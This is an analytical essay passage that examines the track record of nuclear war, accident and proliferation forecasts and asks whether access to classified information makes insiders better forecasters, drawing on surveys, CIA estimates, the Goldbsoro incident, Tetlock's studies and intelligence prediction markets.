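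*Public Perspectives on Nuclear Security* (Herron and Jenkins-Smith, 1998) reports a 1997 survey of 1,212 scientists from neither camp, drawn from the directory *American Men and Women of Science*. They rated the risks of the American arsenal at 3.6, compared with the laboratory staff's 3.0. The two ratings are not directly comparable, because the 1997 questionnaire began with international security and the 1993 one with everyday risks such as pesticides. When Herron and Jenkins-Smith tested both kinds of opening on Albuquerque residents, starting with everyday risks raised the ratings for managing weapons by about one point. If scientists respond in the same way, their rating would have been about 4.4 with the 1993 opening, roughly halfway between those of the laboratory staff and the Union's members.

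The scientists in the directory also rated nuclear threats from abroad lower than the public did, at 5.7 against 6.3, while laboratory staff had rated them higher. So a scientific education probably did not cause the laboratory staff's greater fear of foreign weapons.

### Leaving, joining and adjusting

Selection could produce much of this pattern even if nobody changed their mind or learned a secret. Suppose 100 physicists could work on weapons, and half of them are alarmed about the American arsenal. If 40 of the alarmed physicists and 10 of the calm ones refuse or leave, 20% of the laboratory's staff will be alarmed, compared with 80% of the physicists outside.

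Rotblat's departure fits this pattern, though he left because he thought the reason for building the bomb had gone, not because he had forecast a war. Selection also worked in the other direction, because people who greatly feared the Soviet Union, such as Teller, had a strong reason to build weapons against it. Together, these effects would leave laboratories with staff who worried about foreign weapons and trusted American ones.

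People may also adjust their beliefs after they join. Spending a career on something that might destroy the world is uncomfortable, and believing that the weapons prevent war makes it easier. Gusterson's account of nuclear tests describes one way this could happen. Neither Gusterson nor the pollsters questioned the same people before and after they were hired, so their findings can't separate adjustment from selection. Either way, the calm of laboratory staff is weaker evidence of safety, because some of it would exist even if their secret knowledge were not reassuring.

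### The acceptable rate of accidents

Weapons scientists seldom gave odds of war, but military analysts and engineers gave numbers for accidents. In 1955 an Army office asked how often the country could tolerate an accidental nuclear explosion. The office compared such explosions with the earthquakes, floods and tornadoes of the previous 50 years, and reasoned that the country could survive accidents at the same rate as natural disasters of similar size. A 1957 military report, which Hellman analyzes, reproduced the results.

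| Explosive power, in tons of TNT | Acceptable accidents a year |
|---|---|
| More than 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1–10 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100,000–1 million | 3 in 10,000 |
| 10,000–100,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 1 in 125 |
| 100–1,000 | 1 in 20 |

These rates add up to about 0.06 a year, or one accidental nuclear explosion every 17 years, most likely of a small weapon. The 1957 report expresses unease about the comparison, predicting that the public would accept an earthquake as unavoidable but blame an explosion on the "irresponsible" military and scientists. Hellman also finds the arithmetic careless. If natural disasters killed about 500 Americans a year, the limit for the largest weapons makes sense only if one explosion would kill 50 million people, almost a third of the population.

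These figures were limits rather than forecasts. Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who advised the Pentagon, did make a forecast, which Hellman quotes: "Some day there will be an accidental explosion of a nuclear weapon." He gave no date, so his forecast can't be scored.

*On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, a 1958 RAND study by the sociologist Fred Iklé, proposed locks on the weapons and more use of sensors that would block an unintended detonation. Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion* quotes his later recollection that American weapons had no such locks before 1957, and that one person, perhaps an airman, might sometimes have had access to a weapon alone. He also wrote that deterrence cannot prevent an accident.

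By 1958, thirteen years had passed since the first bombs without an accidental nuclear detonation. That record gave little reassurance, because even at a 10% annual risk there would have been a 25% chance of no such detonation in that time.

Safety engineers later adopted the standard that a weapon in an accident should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* takes its title from this standard. With about one serious accident a year, the limit is roughly 60,000 times stricter than the total risk the Army had been willing to accept.

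### Thirty-two accidents and no nuclear explosion

The Pentagon's official list describes 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Bombers crashed or burned, some bombs went missing, and in several cases the conventional explosives in a weapon went off. Yet Weaver confirms that no accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation has ever happened.

If each of the 32 accidents had carried a 10% chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of no explosions would have been about 3%. At 1% each it would have been 72%, and at one in a million almost 100%. The record is strong evidence that the risk in a typical accident was well below 10%, but it can't distinguish 1% from one in a million. Some of the 32 shouldn't count as tests of that risk, because crews often carried early bombs without the nuclear material needed for a nuclear explosion.

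The record also suggests that the true annual risk was lower than the Army's limit. At that limit of 0.06 accidental explosions a year, the chance of having none from 1957 to 1991 would have been about 13%. Rowan (2015), in *A Perfect Record*, calls the safety record impressive but asks whether it can last, which a count of past accidents can't show.

In a chapter of the volume that Scouras edited, Andrew Bennett counts 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorized detonation. One of the most serious occurred in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs, each with the power of four million tons of TNT. According to Sandia's reports on the crash, published by the National Security Archive (2022), one bomb went through most of the steps toward a detonation as it fell. It did not detonate because a single switch was still set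 to "safe."

For that bomb to meet the later standard, the switch would have had to work 999,999 times out of a million in an aircraft that was breaking up, and few engineers would expect any single switch to be that reliable.

### Why the engineers worried

Sandia's engineers deliberately burned and crushed weapon parts, which gave them evidence that the accident record could not provide. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, signed a letter arguing that seven types of weapon carried by aircraft had to be retired or modified because of safety problems. His staff showed officials a board of damaged parts. William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia for about 30 years, recalled in a 2001 history that some defense officials "reacted so angrily" that their comments made no sense. According to the National Security Archive's account of that history, the Pentagon and the Atomic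 Energy Commission mostly responded by delaying.

Officials and engineers both knew that no accident had caused a nuclear explosion. Officials could take this as proof that the safeguards worked, but the engineers had seen what fire did to the safeguards and knew that a different crash might test them harder. The engineers could check their claim in a laboratory because it was about how equipment behaves in a fire, whereas von Neumann and Szilard had no way to test their forecasts of war.

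Incentives on both sides widened the gap. Officials who accepted the warning would have had to withdraw weapons, pay for changes and admit that they had managed the stockpile badly. Sandia could expect work from any redesign, and people whose job is to find faults may overrate them. But the government eventually acted on some of the concerns. After Sandia's leaders testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* reported the problem, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney in 1990 permanently banned the peacetime loading of one type of nuclear missile on bombers kept on alert. His decision suggests that he thought the risk was more than negligible, but it doesn't prove that an explosion had been likely.

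Secrecy helped officials delay, because outsiders could not examine the burned parts. It also limited what other insiders could learn. Stevens wrote a shortened version of his history so that more weapons specialists could read it, but the Energy Department raised its classification to Secret.

The engineers' alarm may be consistent with the calm that pollsters found among laboratory staff in 1993. Most staff did not work on weapon safety, and by then the government had fixed some of the worst problems and taken its bombers off alert. The same low rating could have been reasonable in 1993 but much too low in 1974.

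## Forecasts of which countries would get nuclear weapons

Nobody could test forecasts of nuclear war by experiment, and the nearest substitute is to check forecasts of which countries would build nuclear weapons, since each new nuclear power added to the ways a war might start. American officials and scholars made hundreds of these forecasts, and the periods they covered have nearly all ended.

### Kennedy's warning

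In a debate with Richard Nixon on 13 October 1960, Senator John F. Kennedy said there were signs that "10, 15, or 20 nations" would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). As president he gave later dates, telling reporters on 21 March 1963 that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also raised the possibility of 15, 20 or 25 at some point in the 1970s (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963).

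| Date | Kennedy's figure | When he gave it | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 | October 1960 | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 | March 1963 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | March 1963 | 7 |

Only ten countries are known to have built nuclear weapons since 1945. They include Israel, which has never declared its weapons; India, which tested a device in 1974; and South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons.

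Kennedy hedged the 1963 figures by saying "may" and making the forecast conditional on failure to get a treaty banning nuclear tests. A reporter had just asked whether he still had any hope for the test-ban talks, so a frightening number also helped his argument. The 1960 forecast had no such condition, and it proved wrong within about four years. When he spoke in March 1963, no country had joined the original four nuclear powers in the 29 months since the debate.

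### The secret estimates

Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces the 1963 warning to a secret memorandum Defense Secretary Robert McNamara sent Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara thought that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He expected many others to follow if the cost fell to between a half and a fifth of its level at the time. China and Israel had weapons by 1973, India and South Africa got them later, and the other four never did.

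A table in the memorandum estimated how soon each country could test a device and how much it wanted one. These are the main entries:

| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Never built one |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Had a weapon by 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Never built one |
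| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built one |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built one |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | Never built one |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | Never built one |

Six of these countries could have tested within five years, but only two of the six had weapons by 1973. If McNamara had counted only countries with at least moderate motivation, his list would have been China, Israel and West Germany, and he would have been right about two of the three. That rule is easy to choose in hindsight, but the memorandum contained the information for a less alarming forecast than the one Kennedy gave the public.

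In June 1963, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* gave a calmer forecast than McNamara's. The intelligence agencies' estimates of how soon countries could test matched his, but they expected no widespread proliferation over the next ten years. They thought political and military considerations would probably matter more than wealth or technical skill. Canada had chosen not to build nuclear weapons, Japan was deeply reluctant, and West Germany faced treaty restrictions, opposition at home and the danger of provoking Moscow. The agencies believed that only China had started a weapons program, and that Israel would probably try to build weapons unless other countries stopped it.

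This ten-year forecast was very good. The agencies said a Chinese test was most likely in late 1964 or after, and China tested in October 1964. Israel had an operational weapon by May 1967, according to a history cited in *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (Burr 2005). India tested 11 months after the forecast period ended. The agencies were less accurate about programs already under way. They believed Sweden was doing only peaceful research, but its military was running a covert weapons research program.

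Later estimates were worse on some countries. In October 1964, days after the Chinese test, the agencies put the chances at "better than even" that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years. Burr says India took almost ten years to make that decision, but Lavoy believes it had been running a covert bomb program since the 1950s, so whether the estimate was wrong depends on what counts as a decision. The agencies also judged that Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided whether to build the bomb, which Burr (2012) calls a mistake. In December 1964 the CIA went further and wrote that Israel had probably decided against building the bomb, but Israel had one within two and a half years.

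McNamara and the agencies were all insiders, so access to secrets does not explain why they differed. The public heard Kennedy's warning immediately but could not weigh it against the agencies' view, because the CIA kept their reasoning about particular countries secret for decades.

### Scoring 199 judgments

Abbot Smith of the CIA had given up trying to calculate a batting average for the agencies' estimates. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, managed it by keeping to one subject. He describes much of the method in an *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, and it went roughly as follows:

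1. He took seven secret estimates, dated from 1957 to 1966, and found 253 judgments about whether countries intended, or would come to intend, to get nuclear weapons.
2. He set aside 54 that were too vague to test because they used words such as "could," "might" or "possibly." That left 199.
3. He turned the wording of each into a probability. Unless the agencies gave a shorter period, he allowed ten years for the forecast to come true.
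4. He compared the judgments with a scholarly dataset of which governments had pursued the bomb. A judgment was correct if it put the chance above 50% and the event happened, or below 50% and it did not.

Just under 80% of the forecasts were correct. Accuracy rose from 39% in 1957 to 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960, and was 87% across 1960–66.

Calibration improved too. When the agencies sounded certain in the 1950s, they were wrong more often than right.

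| Probability given | Happened, 1957–58 | Happened, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 1 | 9% of 35 |
| 20% | 0 of 3 | 16% of 25 |
| 75% | 35% of 17 | 76% of 33 |
| 95% | 80% of 5 | 82% of 11 |
| 100% | 43% of 14 | 94% of 31 |

The Brier score calculated from these tables is about 0.38 for the 1950s and 0.12 for the 1960s (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the agencies did worse than that in 1957 and 1958. They also did worse than if they had predicted restraint every time, which would have been correct in 58% of cases, compared with their 49%. In the 1960s, predicting restraint every time would have been correct in 64% of cases, and the agencies easily beat that.

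The 199 judgments provide less evidence than 199 independent tests would. West Germany and Japan account for 20 each and India for 18, and the agencies often repeated a view from one estimate to the next. The scores also depend on what counts as pursuing a bomb. With a rival dataset, the share correct falls to 75%, though the improvement after 1958 remains. Miller didn't compare the agencies with outsiders, so the study can't show whether a careful newspaper reader would have done as well.

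### Why the forecasts improved

Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. The records that Burr published show signs of this. After the 1958 estimate called Sweden a strong candidate, the Army attaché at the American embassy in Stockholm mostly accepted the judgment, but the economics counselor there thought it exaggerated what Sweden could do. In October the board that approved the estimates complained that its sources on French plans were poor. The State Department sent the complaint to embassies and asked them to report more.

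The improvement was greatest for the countries that officials identified as intelligence targets in 1958. The chance that a judgment about one of these countries was correct rose by about 70 percentage points, compared with about 14 for other countries. This is Miller's best evidence, but the judgments on the target countries had started with a very poor Brier score of 0.52, so they were likely to improve somewhat whatever officials did.

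He also tested several other explanations, but most don't fit the timing. Accuracy had already jumped by 1960, before Kennedy made the spread of nuclear weapons a higher priority and governments signed treaties against it. New staff can't easily explain the jump either. Five of the 13 members of the board that supervised the estimates left between 1957 and 1958, but the number of original members was the same in 1960 as in 1958.

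Much of the improvement in forecasts came in judgments about Japan and American allies in Europe. Corona satellites began flying at about the right time to contribute, but they photographed countries such as China, India and Israel. It is also hard to tell from a photograph of a reactor what a government will do with it. The intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson, whom Miller quotes, wrote that India's choice was a question that "no one, not even the Indian government itself, could answer."

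The share of untestable judgments was slightly lower in the 1960s than in the 1950s, so vaguer language probably doesn't explain the agencies' higher score. The agencies also did much better on seven countries they had repeatedly misjudged in the 1950s, including Canada, Italy and Sweden, which suggests the improvement didn't come only from moving on to easier countries.

Learning is therefore the most plausible explanation, though the evidence is only seven estimates. In 1957 the agencies were nearly certain that more and more countries would get the bomb over the next decade. Three years later only France had, and the agencies may have learned partly just by noticing this. To check whether they had simply been lucky, Miller compared their reasoning on West Germany and Japan with later histories. He found it mostly sound, although they gave too much weight to treaty limits on West Germany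 and to antinuclear feeling in Japan.

### Did the agencies cry wolf?

Other scholars are more critical. They argue that American agencies have tended to predict more proliferation than occurred because analysts focused too much on what countries could build and too little on whether they wanted to. The agencies had made a related mistake in the missile gap, when they estimated how many missiles Moscow might need before they had found any deployed.

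Miller's figures support this criticism for the 1950s. In 1957 and 1958 the agencies wrongly predicted proliferation 18 times and wrongly predicted restraint four times. From 1960 to 1966 they made the opposite error more often, wrongly predicting restraint 13 times and proliferation eight times.

Forecasts became pessimistic again in the 1970s, at least about the general trend. A December 1975 CIA study described by Burr found "no hope of preventing nuclear proliferation." According to a 1985 review that Lavoy quotes, the agencies in 1982 discussed proliferation as a matter "more of when rather than if." But the review concluded that developing countries had weaker reasons to want the bomb than analysts had once thought.

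Judgments about particular countries were more accurate. Miller scored a 1974 estimate in the same way and found 89% correct. Intelligence analysts later called Libya "highly unlikely" to get a nuclear weapon within ten years, according to *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (Burr, 2013). Both verdicts on the agencies can therefore be right. Analysts writing about a single country, such as Sweden, have to consider whether it wants a bomb. When they write about the whole world, they mostly see the number of reactors and technicians growing, and can easily forget that each government still has to decide to build one.

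### Did the warnings work?

Kennedy's forecast may have helped prevent what he predicted. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban in August 1963. After China's test, President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary. The committee told him that a major American effort had "promise of success in halting or retarding" the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*. Lavoy credits Johnson's policy with slowing the spread considerably.

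The agencies' June 1963 estimate is a reason to doubt that policy was the main cause of low proliferation. Before the test ban existed and before Johnson took office, the agencies had already predicted little proliferation, mainly from motives they could observe. But some of those motives depended on Washington. The agencies warned that West German interest in a bomb would rise if Germans stopped trusting American protection, and Japan relied on the same protection. American policy probably deserves real credit for keeping those two countries from getting nuclear weapons. It is much harder to believe that without it there would have been 20 nuclear powers by 1975 instead of seven.

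### Specialists and generalists

Unlike the agencies' record, the forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues collected in 1988 and 1997 include a comparison group. The samples were small, with 13 people in 1988 (four of them specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread) and 34 in 1997 (11 of them specialists). Most finished the proliferation questions in about an hour. Three of the countries they judged had become declared nuclear powers by 2022: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006.

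| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Average 25-year chance given to countries that went nuclear | 72% | 52% |
| Average 25-year chance given to countries that did not | 9% | 13% |
| Forecasts above 50% that were false positives | 23% (15 of 66) | 45% (37 of 83) |
| Share of actual cases given more than 50% | 68% | 29% |

The last two rows also include the 5- and 10-year forecasts. Specialists raised fewer false alarms and correctly predicted more than twice the share of real cases, so their better scores did not come from always predicting that a country would get nuclear weapons or always predicting that it wouldn't. Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as though Iran had become a nuclear power after 2008, and the specialists' lead grew slightly. The lead shrank but did not disappear when they rescored the forecasts as if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had gone nuclear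 as well.

All the real successes come from three countries, and two of them, India and Pakistan, tested in the same month, so a single good theory about South Asia could account for much of the lead. One participant gave such a theory in 1997, writing that "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them." This forecaster made exceptions for India and Pakistan, which they thought were about to declare themselves nuclear powers, and for North Korea, which they thought was five to ten years away. North Korea tested nine years later.

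That reasoning did not require classified information. The study defined specialists by training and professional identity rather than clearances, so their success is evidence that expertise helped, but not that classified access did. Tetlock had asked about classified access in earlier work.

The questions were also a poor test of secret knowledge, because a country counted only if it declared itself a nuclear power and tested a weapon. In 1988 South Africa was secretly building bombs, but it ended the program the next year and never declared itself a nuclear power while it had the weapons. A forecaster who knew about the bombs might well have given it a high chance of declaring itself, and would then have scored worse than someone who didn't know about them.

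### From proliferation to war

The specialists' skill at forecasting proliferation does not show that they were better at forecasting nuclear war. In 1997 they put the chance of nuclear use lower than the other participants did, and they scored better on that question only because there was no war. If war had come, even as late as 2007 to 2022, their Brier score would have been worse, at 0.40 against 0.37 for the rest.

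Tetlock and colleagues argue that a logarithmic score suits catastrophes better than the Brier score. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. If a war breaks out, forecasters who gave it a 5% and a 1% chance get similar Brier scores, 0.90 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores are 3.0 and 4.6. Logarithmic scoring therefore gives forecasters a stronger reason not to round a small risk of disaster down to zero.

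Rounding was a problem in this study because the answer sheet offered only steps of ten percentage points. Anyone who thought an event had a 2% chance had to answer 0% or 10%. Zeros made up 65% of all the judgments about proliferation and borders.

People who expected more countries to get the bomb were also about as likely as others to expect one to be used, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.15. The specialists' estimates of war were lower than the others' only over shorter periods. On average, specialists put the chance of nuclear use within 100 years at 40% and the others put it at 42%, or about half a percent a year for both groups.

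## Tests of whether secret information improves forecasts

Tetlock asked about classified access in the research for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Almost 300 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics gave him forecasts over a project that ran for nearly 20 years. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, the experts usually divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock then looked for traits that the more accurate experts shared, and past access to classified information was not one of them. Style of thinking mattered more, since experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions did better than those who relied on one big theory.

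The finding concerns past access to classified information. A former official who answered Tetlock from public information was only partly an insider. The result therefore counts against the idea that years of handling secrets make someone a better judge of world politics, but it has little bearing on analysts who are reading current intercepts.

*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) scored more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events in a later forecasting tournament. Accuracy was linked to several factors that don't require a security clearance. The more accurate forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds, and training in probability and working in teams also helped.

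### Where the 30% claim came from

Many people have heard that superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, beat intelligence analysts with classified access by 30%. The claim became public on 1 November 2013 in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed*. Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. His source was an unnamed participant in the project. The following April, New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) repeated the figure in a report on one superforecaster, who said she usually just did a Google search.

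The analysts in the comparison used a prediction market, in which traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs $0.60, the price implies a chance of about 60%. The analysts traded points instead of money. The agencies' research arm, IARPA, helped launch the market on their classified network in 2010, and about 4,300 analysts made some 190,000 forecasts before the funding ran out in 2020. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes the market's history.

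Seth Goldstein, a program manager at IARPA, and his colleagues compared this market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate. But Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at the company that grew out of the project, have since explained that this method combined forecasts from both ordinary volunteers and superforecasters. They have no data comparing superforecasters alone with the analysts, and they admit that imprecise wording on the company's website added to the confusion. They also can't say what Ignatius saw. When his column appeared, fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed.

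The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. According to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review posted by the research consultancy Arb (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), the result depended heavily on which of the project's methods Goldstein's team compared with the analysts' market.

| How the project combined its volunteers' forecasts | Result against the analysts' market |
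|---|---|
| Best weighted formula | 34.7% more accurate |
| The volunteers' own prediction market | About equal |
| Plain average | Notably worse |

The winning formula took each person's latest forecast and gave more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and promising scores on psychological tests. It then pushed the combined figure toward 0% or 100%. This last step makes sense when people hold different evidence, because ten people who each say 70% for separate reasons know more together than any one of them does. One common version turns a probability p into p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which moves 70% to about 84%. If such events happen 84% of the time, this adjustment improves the expected Brier score by 14%, from 0.152 to 0.131, without any new information.

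Atanasov (2017) found a similar pattern in the public tournament, where prices in the volunteers' market beat the plain average of people's forecasts but lost to team forecasts that a formula had weighted and recalibrated. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a speaker who said that the project beat the classified market by 25% or 30%, and that superforecasters were beating the project's own public market by about the same margin. If the same group beat both markets by about the same margin, the markets were about equally accurate, even though only the classified market's traders had access to secret information.

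Critics also object that few people used the analysts' market and that Goldstein's team picked the winning method after seeing the results. The objection about thin trading is stronger, because a market price changes only when somebody trades and can stay wrong for days after important news if few people are watching. Picking the winner afterward probably matters less, because Goldstein and his colleagues replied that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of the winning one.

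Volunteers who used search engines and traded in a separate prediction market did about as well as analysts with access to classified files. This is some evidence that secret information added little on these questions. But the questions had to be suitable for the public, which excluded any that would have revealed a secret. Analysts could also choose which questions to trade on, so some may have traded outside their expertise, such as a specialist on East Africa forecasting the price of the rouble. A fair test would give the same questions to two similar groups, let only one of them read the secret files, and combine both groups' answers in the same way, but no agency has published such a test.

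### Reports, readers and the market

Analysts make most of their forecasts in written reports rather than in markets. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) posted 99 forecasts from 41 reports as questions on the classified market. The agencies considered these reports among their best. The reports rarely used numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each forecast implied. On average, these estimates missed the outcome by 42 percentage points, compared with 30 for the market.

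Everyone in this study had a clearance, so it compares ways of forecasting rather than people with and without access. It also shows that analysts still interpreted the same report differently, as Sherman Kent had found with the phrase "serious possibility" 60 years earlier. On 83 of the questions, at least two analysts read the same report, and on 22 of those their estimates of what it meant differed by 50 points or more.

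The psychologist David Mandel doubts that the readers were judging the reports at all. Each reader gave a personal forecast, estimated what the report implied, and then gave a second personal forecast. In *Too soon to tell* (2019), he found that a reader's estimate of the report followed the reader's own opinion fairly closely (a correlation of 0.52). He also scored the readers' personal forecasts.

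| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| The agencies' prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading | 0.150 |

Individual analysts therefore did as well as the whole market, which weakens the case that the market won through the wisdom of crowds. The last row is more relevant to whether secrets improve forecasts, because it comes closest to a before-and-after test. Cleared analysts made a forecast, read a sensitive report by the agencies' leading experts, and forecast again, and their average score improved by more than a fifth.

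That figure may be too good, though. Mandel reports a standard deviation of 0.355 for the scores after reading, which is almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. It would mean nearly every reader had been completely certain, rightly or wrongly, so an error in the table seems more likely. Stastny and Lehner counted 113 forecasts that became more accurate after reading and 91 that became less accurate, a difference that chance could explain. The clearest gains came in 37 cases where readers moved away from what they thought the report concluded, and in 32 of these they ended up closer to the truth. The facts in a report may have been more useful than its forecasts, although 37 cases are not many.

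The reports and the market both predicted too much change. Their calibration figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened. Answering 0% to every question would have given an average error of 18 percentage points, well below the market's 30. But it would also have missed all 18 events that happened, which are the ones government analysts are employed to predict.

### Cautious analysts and overconfident officials

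The best published record of an intelligence office's forecasts comes from Canada. In a 2014 paper, Mandel and Alan Barnes, a former Canadian intelligence official, scored 1,514 forecasts by analysts who covered the Middle East for the government's assessment secretariat. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and their main fault was underconfidence. An underconfident forecaster might give each of a set of events a 75% chance when 90% of them happen. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and more policy-relevant ones, perhaps because an error on an important question would have had worse consequences for them.

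One measure of calibration is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Stastny and Lehner report 0.016 for the Canadians, 0.047 for the American market and 0.097 for the American reports. The square roots of these figures give typical gaps of about 13, 22 and 31 percentage points. The Canadian result shows that people who work with secrets can forecast well. But nobody put the same questions to a group without access, so how much the secrets contributed is unknown. The Canadian questions may also have been easier than the American ones.

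In the United States, the CIA's validity studies lapsed in the 1960s, and Friedman and Zeckhauser write in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the agencies do not systematically assess the accuracy of their estimates. One official told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished reports had cited the prediction market in its lifetime. When they asked 25 national security professionals why it was used so little, 60% pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as a lack of professional incentives to use the forecasts, and 56% to a lack of interest in numerical probabilities.

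A much larger study, Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), found the opposite fault from the Canadian one. It surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who were attending military colleges. They made 63,130 judgments about whether statements were true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

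When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. When they gave it 10%, it was true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

Friedman also tested for a bias toward false positives. He asked some officials for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such pairs, the sum averaged 110% and exceeded 100% in 244. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. If so, an official who is asked "Will they attack?" starts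 with a slight bias toward yes.

A randomly chosen group of officials first spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. They scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). That is a large improvement for two minutes of reading, but they still did worse than someone who answered 50% every time.

The officials answered the survey quickly, with no secret files to consult, no colleagues to argue with and little reason to try hard, so the results can't show whether classified information helps. They do suggest that a national security career does not eliminate ordinary overconfidence. In one comparison, 775 people recruited from outside government took the same survey as a class at the US National War College and were about as overconfident. The Canadian results probably differ mostly because those analysts were writing about a region they knew,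 in reports that their managers would read.

Blame can also push the same agency toward false alarms in one decade and missed warnings in the next. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe this cycle in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, with critics attacking the American agencies for missing the plot of 11 September 2001 and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. An agency under such pressure can change how much evidence it requires before giving a warning, without getting any better at telling real threats from imaginary ones. In the standard statistical model, an analyst who catches 30% of coups with a 5% rate of false alarms is as skilled as one who catches 80% with a 39% rate. Good secret information should raise skill, but fear of blame changes only the threshold for warning, so an insider may be more pessimistic than an outsider without being more skilled.

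### How secrecy can make forecasts worse

People tend to judge information as better because it is labelled secret, a habit called the secrecy heuristic. Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd demonstrated it with three experiments in "The Secrecy Heuristic" (2014).

1. In the first, participants made recommendations on a foreign policy question after reading both secret and public information. They gave the secret information more weight.
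2. In the second, they read two real government papers that took opposite sides on whether to block a sale of fighter jets. Chance decided which paper carried the description "secret," and participants tended to rate that one as more accurate and better reasoned.
3. In the third, everyone read the same National Security Council memo about selling jets to Taiwan. People who believed that it had been secret thought it was of higher quality, and thought the officials who relied on it had decided more wisely.

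The label was assigned at random, so it must have caused the difference. But the participants were ordinary people, and officials who read secrets every day may be less impressed by them. The experiments also measured what participants thought of the information, not the accuracy of forecasts.

Still, the effect on a forecast could be large. Suppose an analyst gives an attack a 10% chance, then reads an agent's report that is twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it isn't. The report should raise her estimate to 18%. If she treats it as six times as likely, rather than twice, because it is secret, her estimate will rise to 40%. This tendency to overrate secret information also helps explain why the Gaither Committee's leaked warnings were so influential in 1957.

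Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can find a mistake. The KGB officers in London who doubted Operation RYaN could not ask a newspaper editor or a professor whether lights in government offices meant anything. The agencies' prediction market had a milder version of this problem. A classified market must limit who takes part and so struggles to attract enough trading, according to a white paper on government forecasting that one of its authors quotes in a comment on the review by technicalities and colleagues. Tetlock told the Post that too much information can also overwhelm analysts.

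Daniel Ellsberg thought the worst effect of secret information was on whom officials would listen to. In his 2002 memoir *Secrets*, he recalls warning Henry Kissinger in late 1968, when Kissinger was about to become national security adviser and receive clearances above Top Secret. Ellsberg predicted that Kissinger would first be thrilled by the new material, then feel foolish for having written about these subjects for years without it. Within weeks he would start to think of everyone who lacked it as a fool. He would take two or three years to notice how often the material was wrong or incomplete. By then he would no longer be able to learn from people without clearances, because while they talked he would be wondering what they would say if they knew what he knew.

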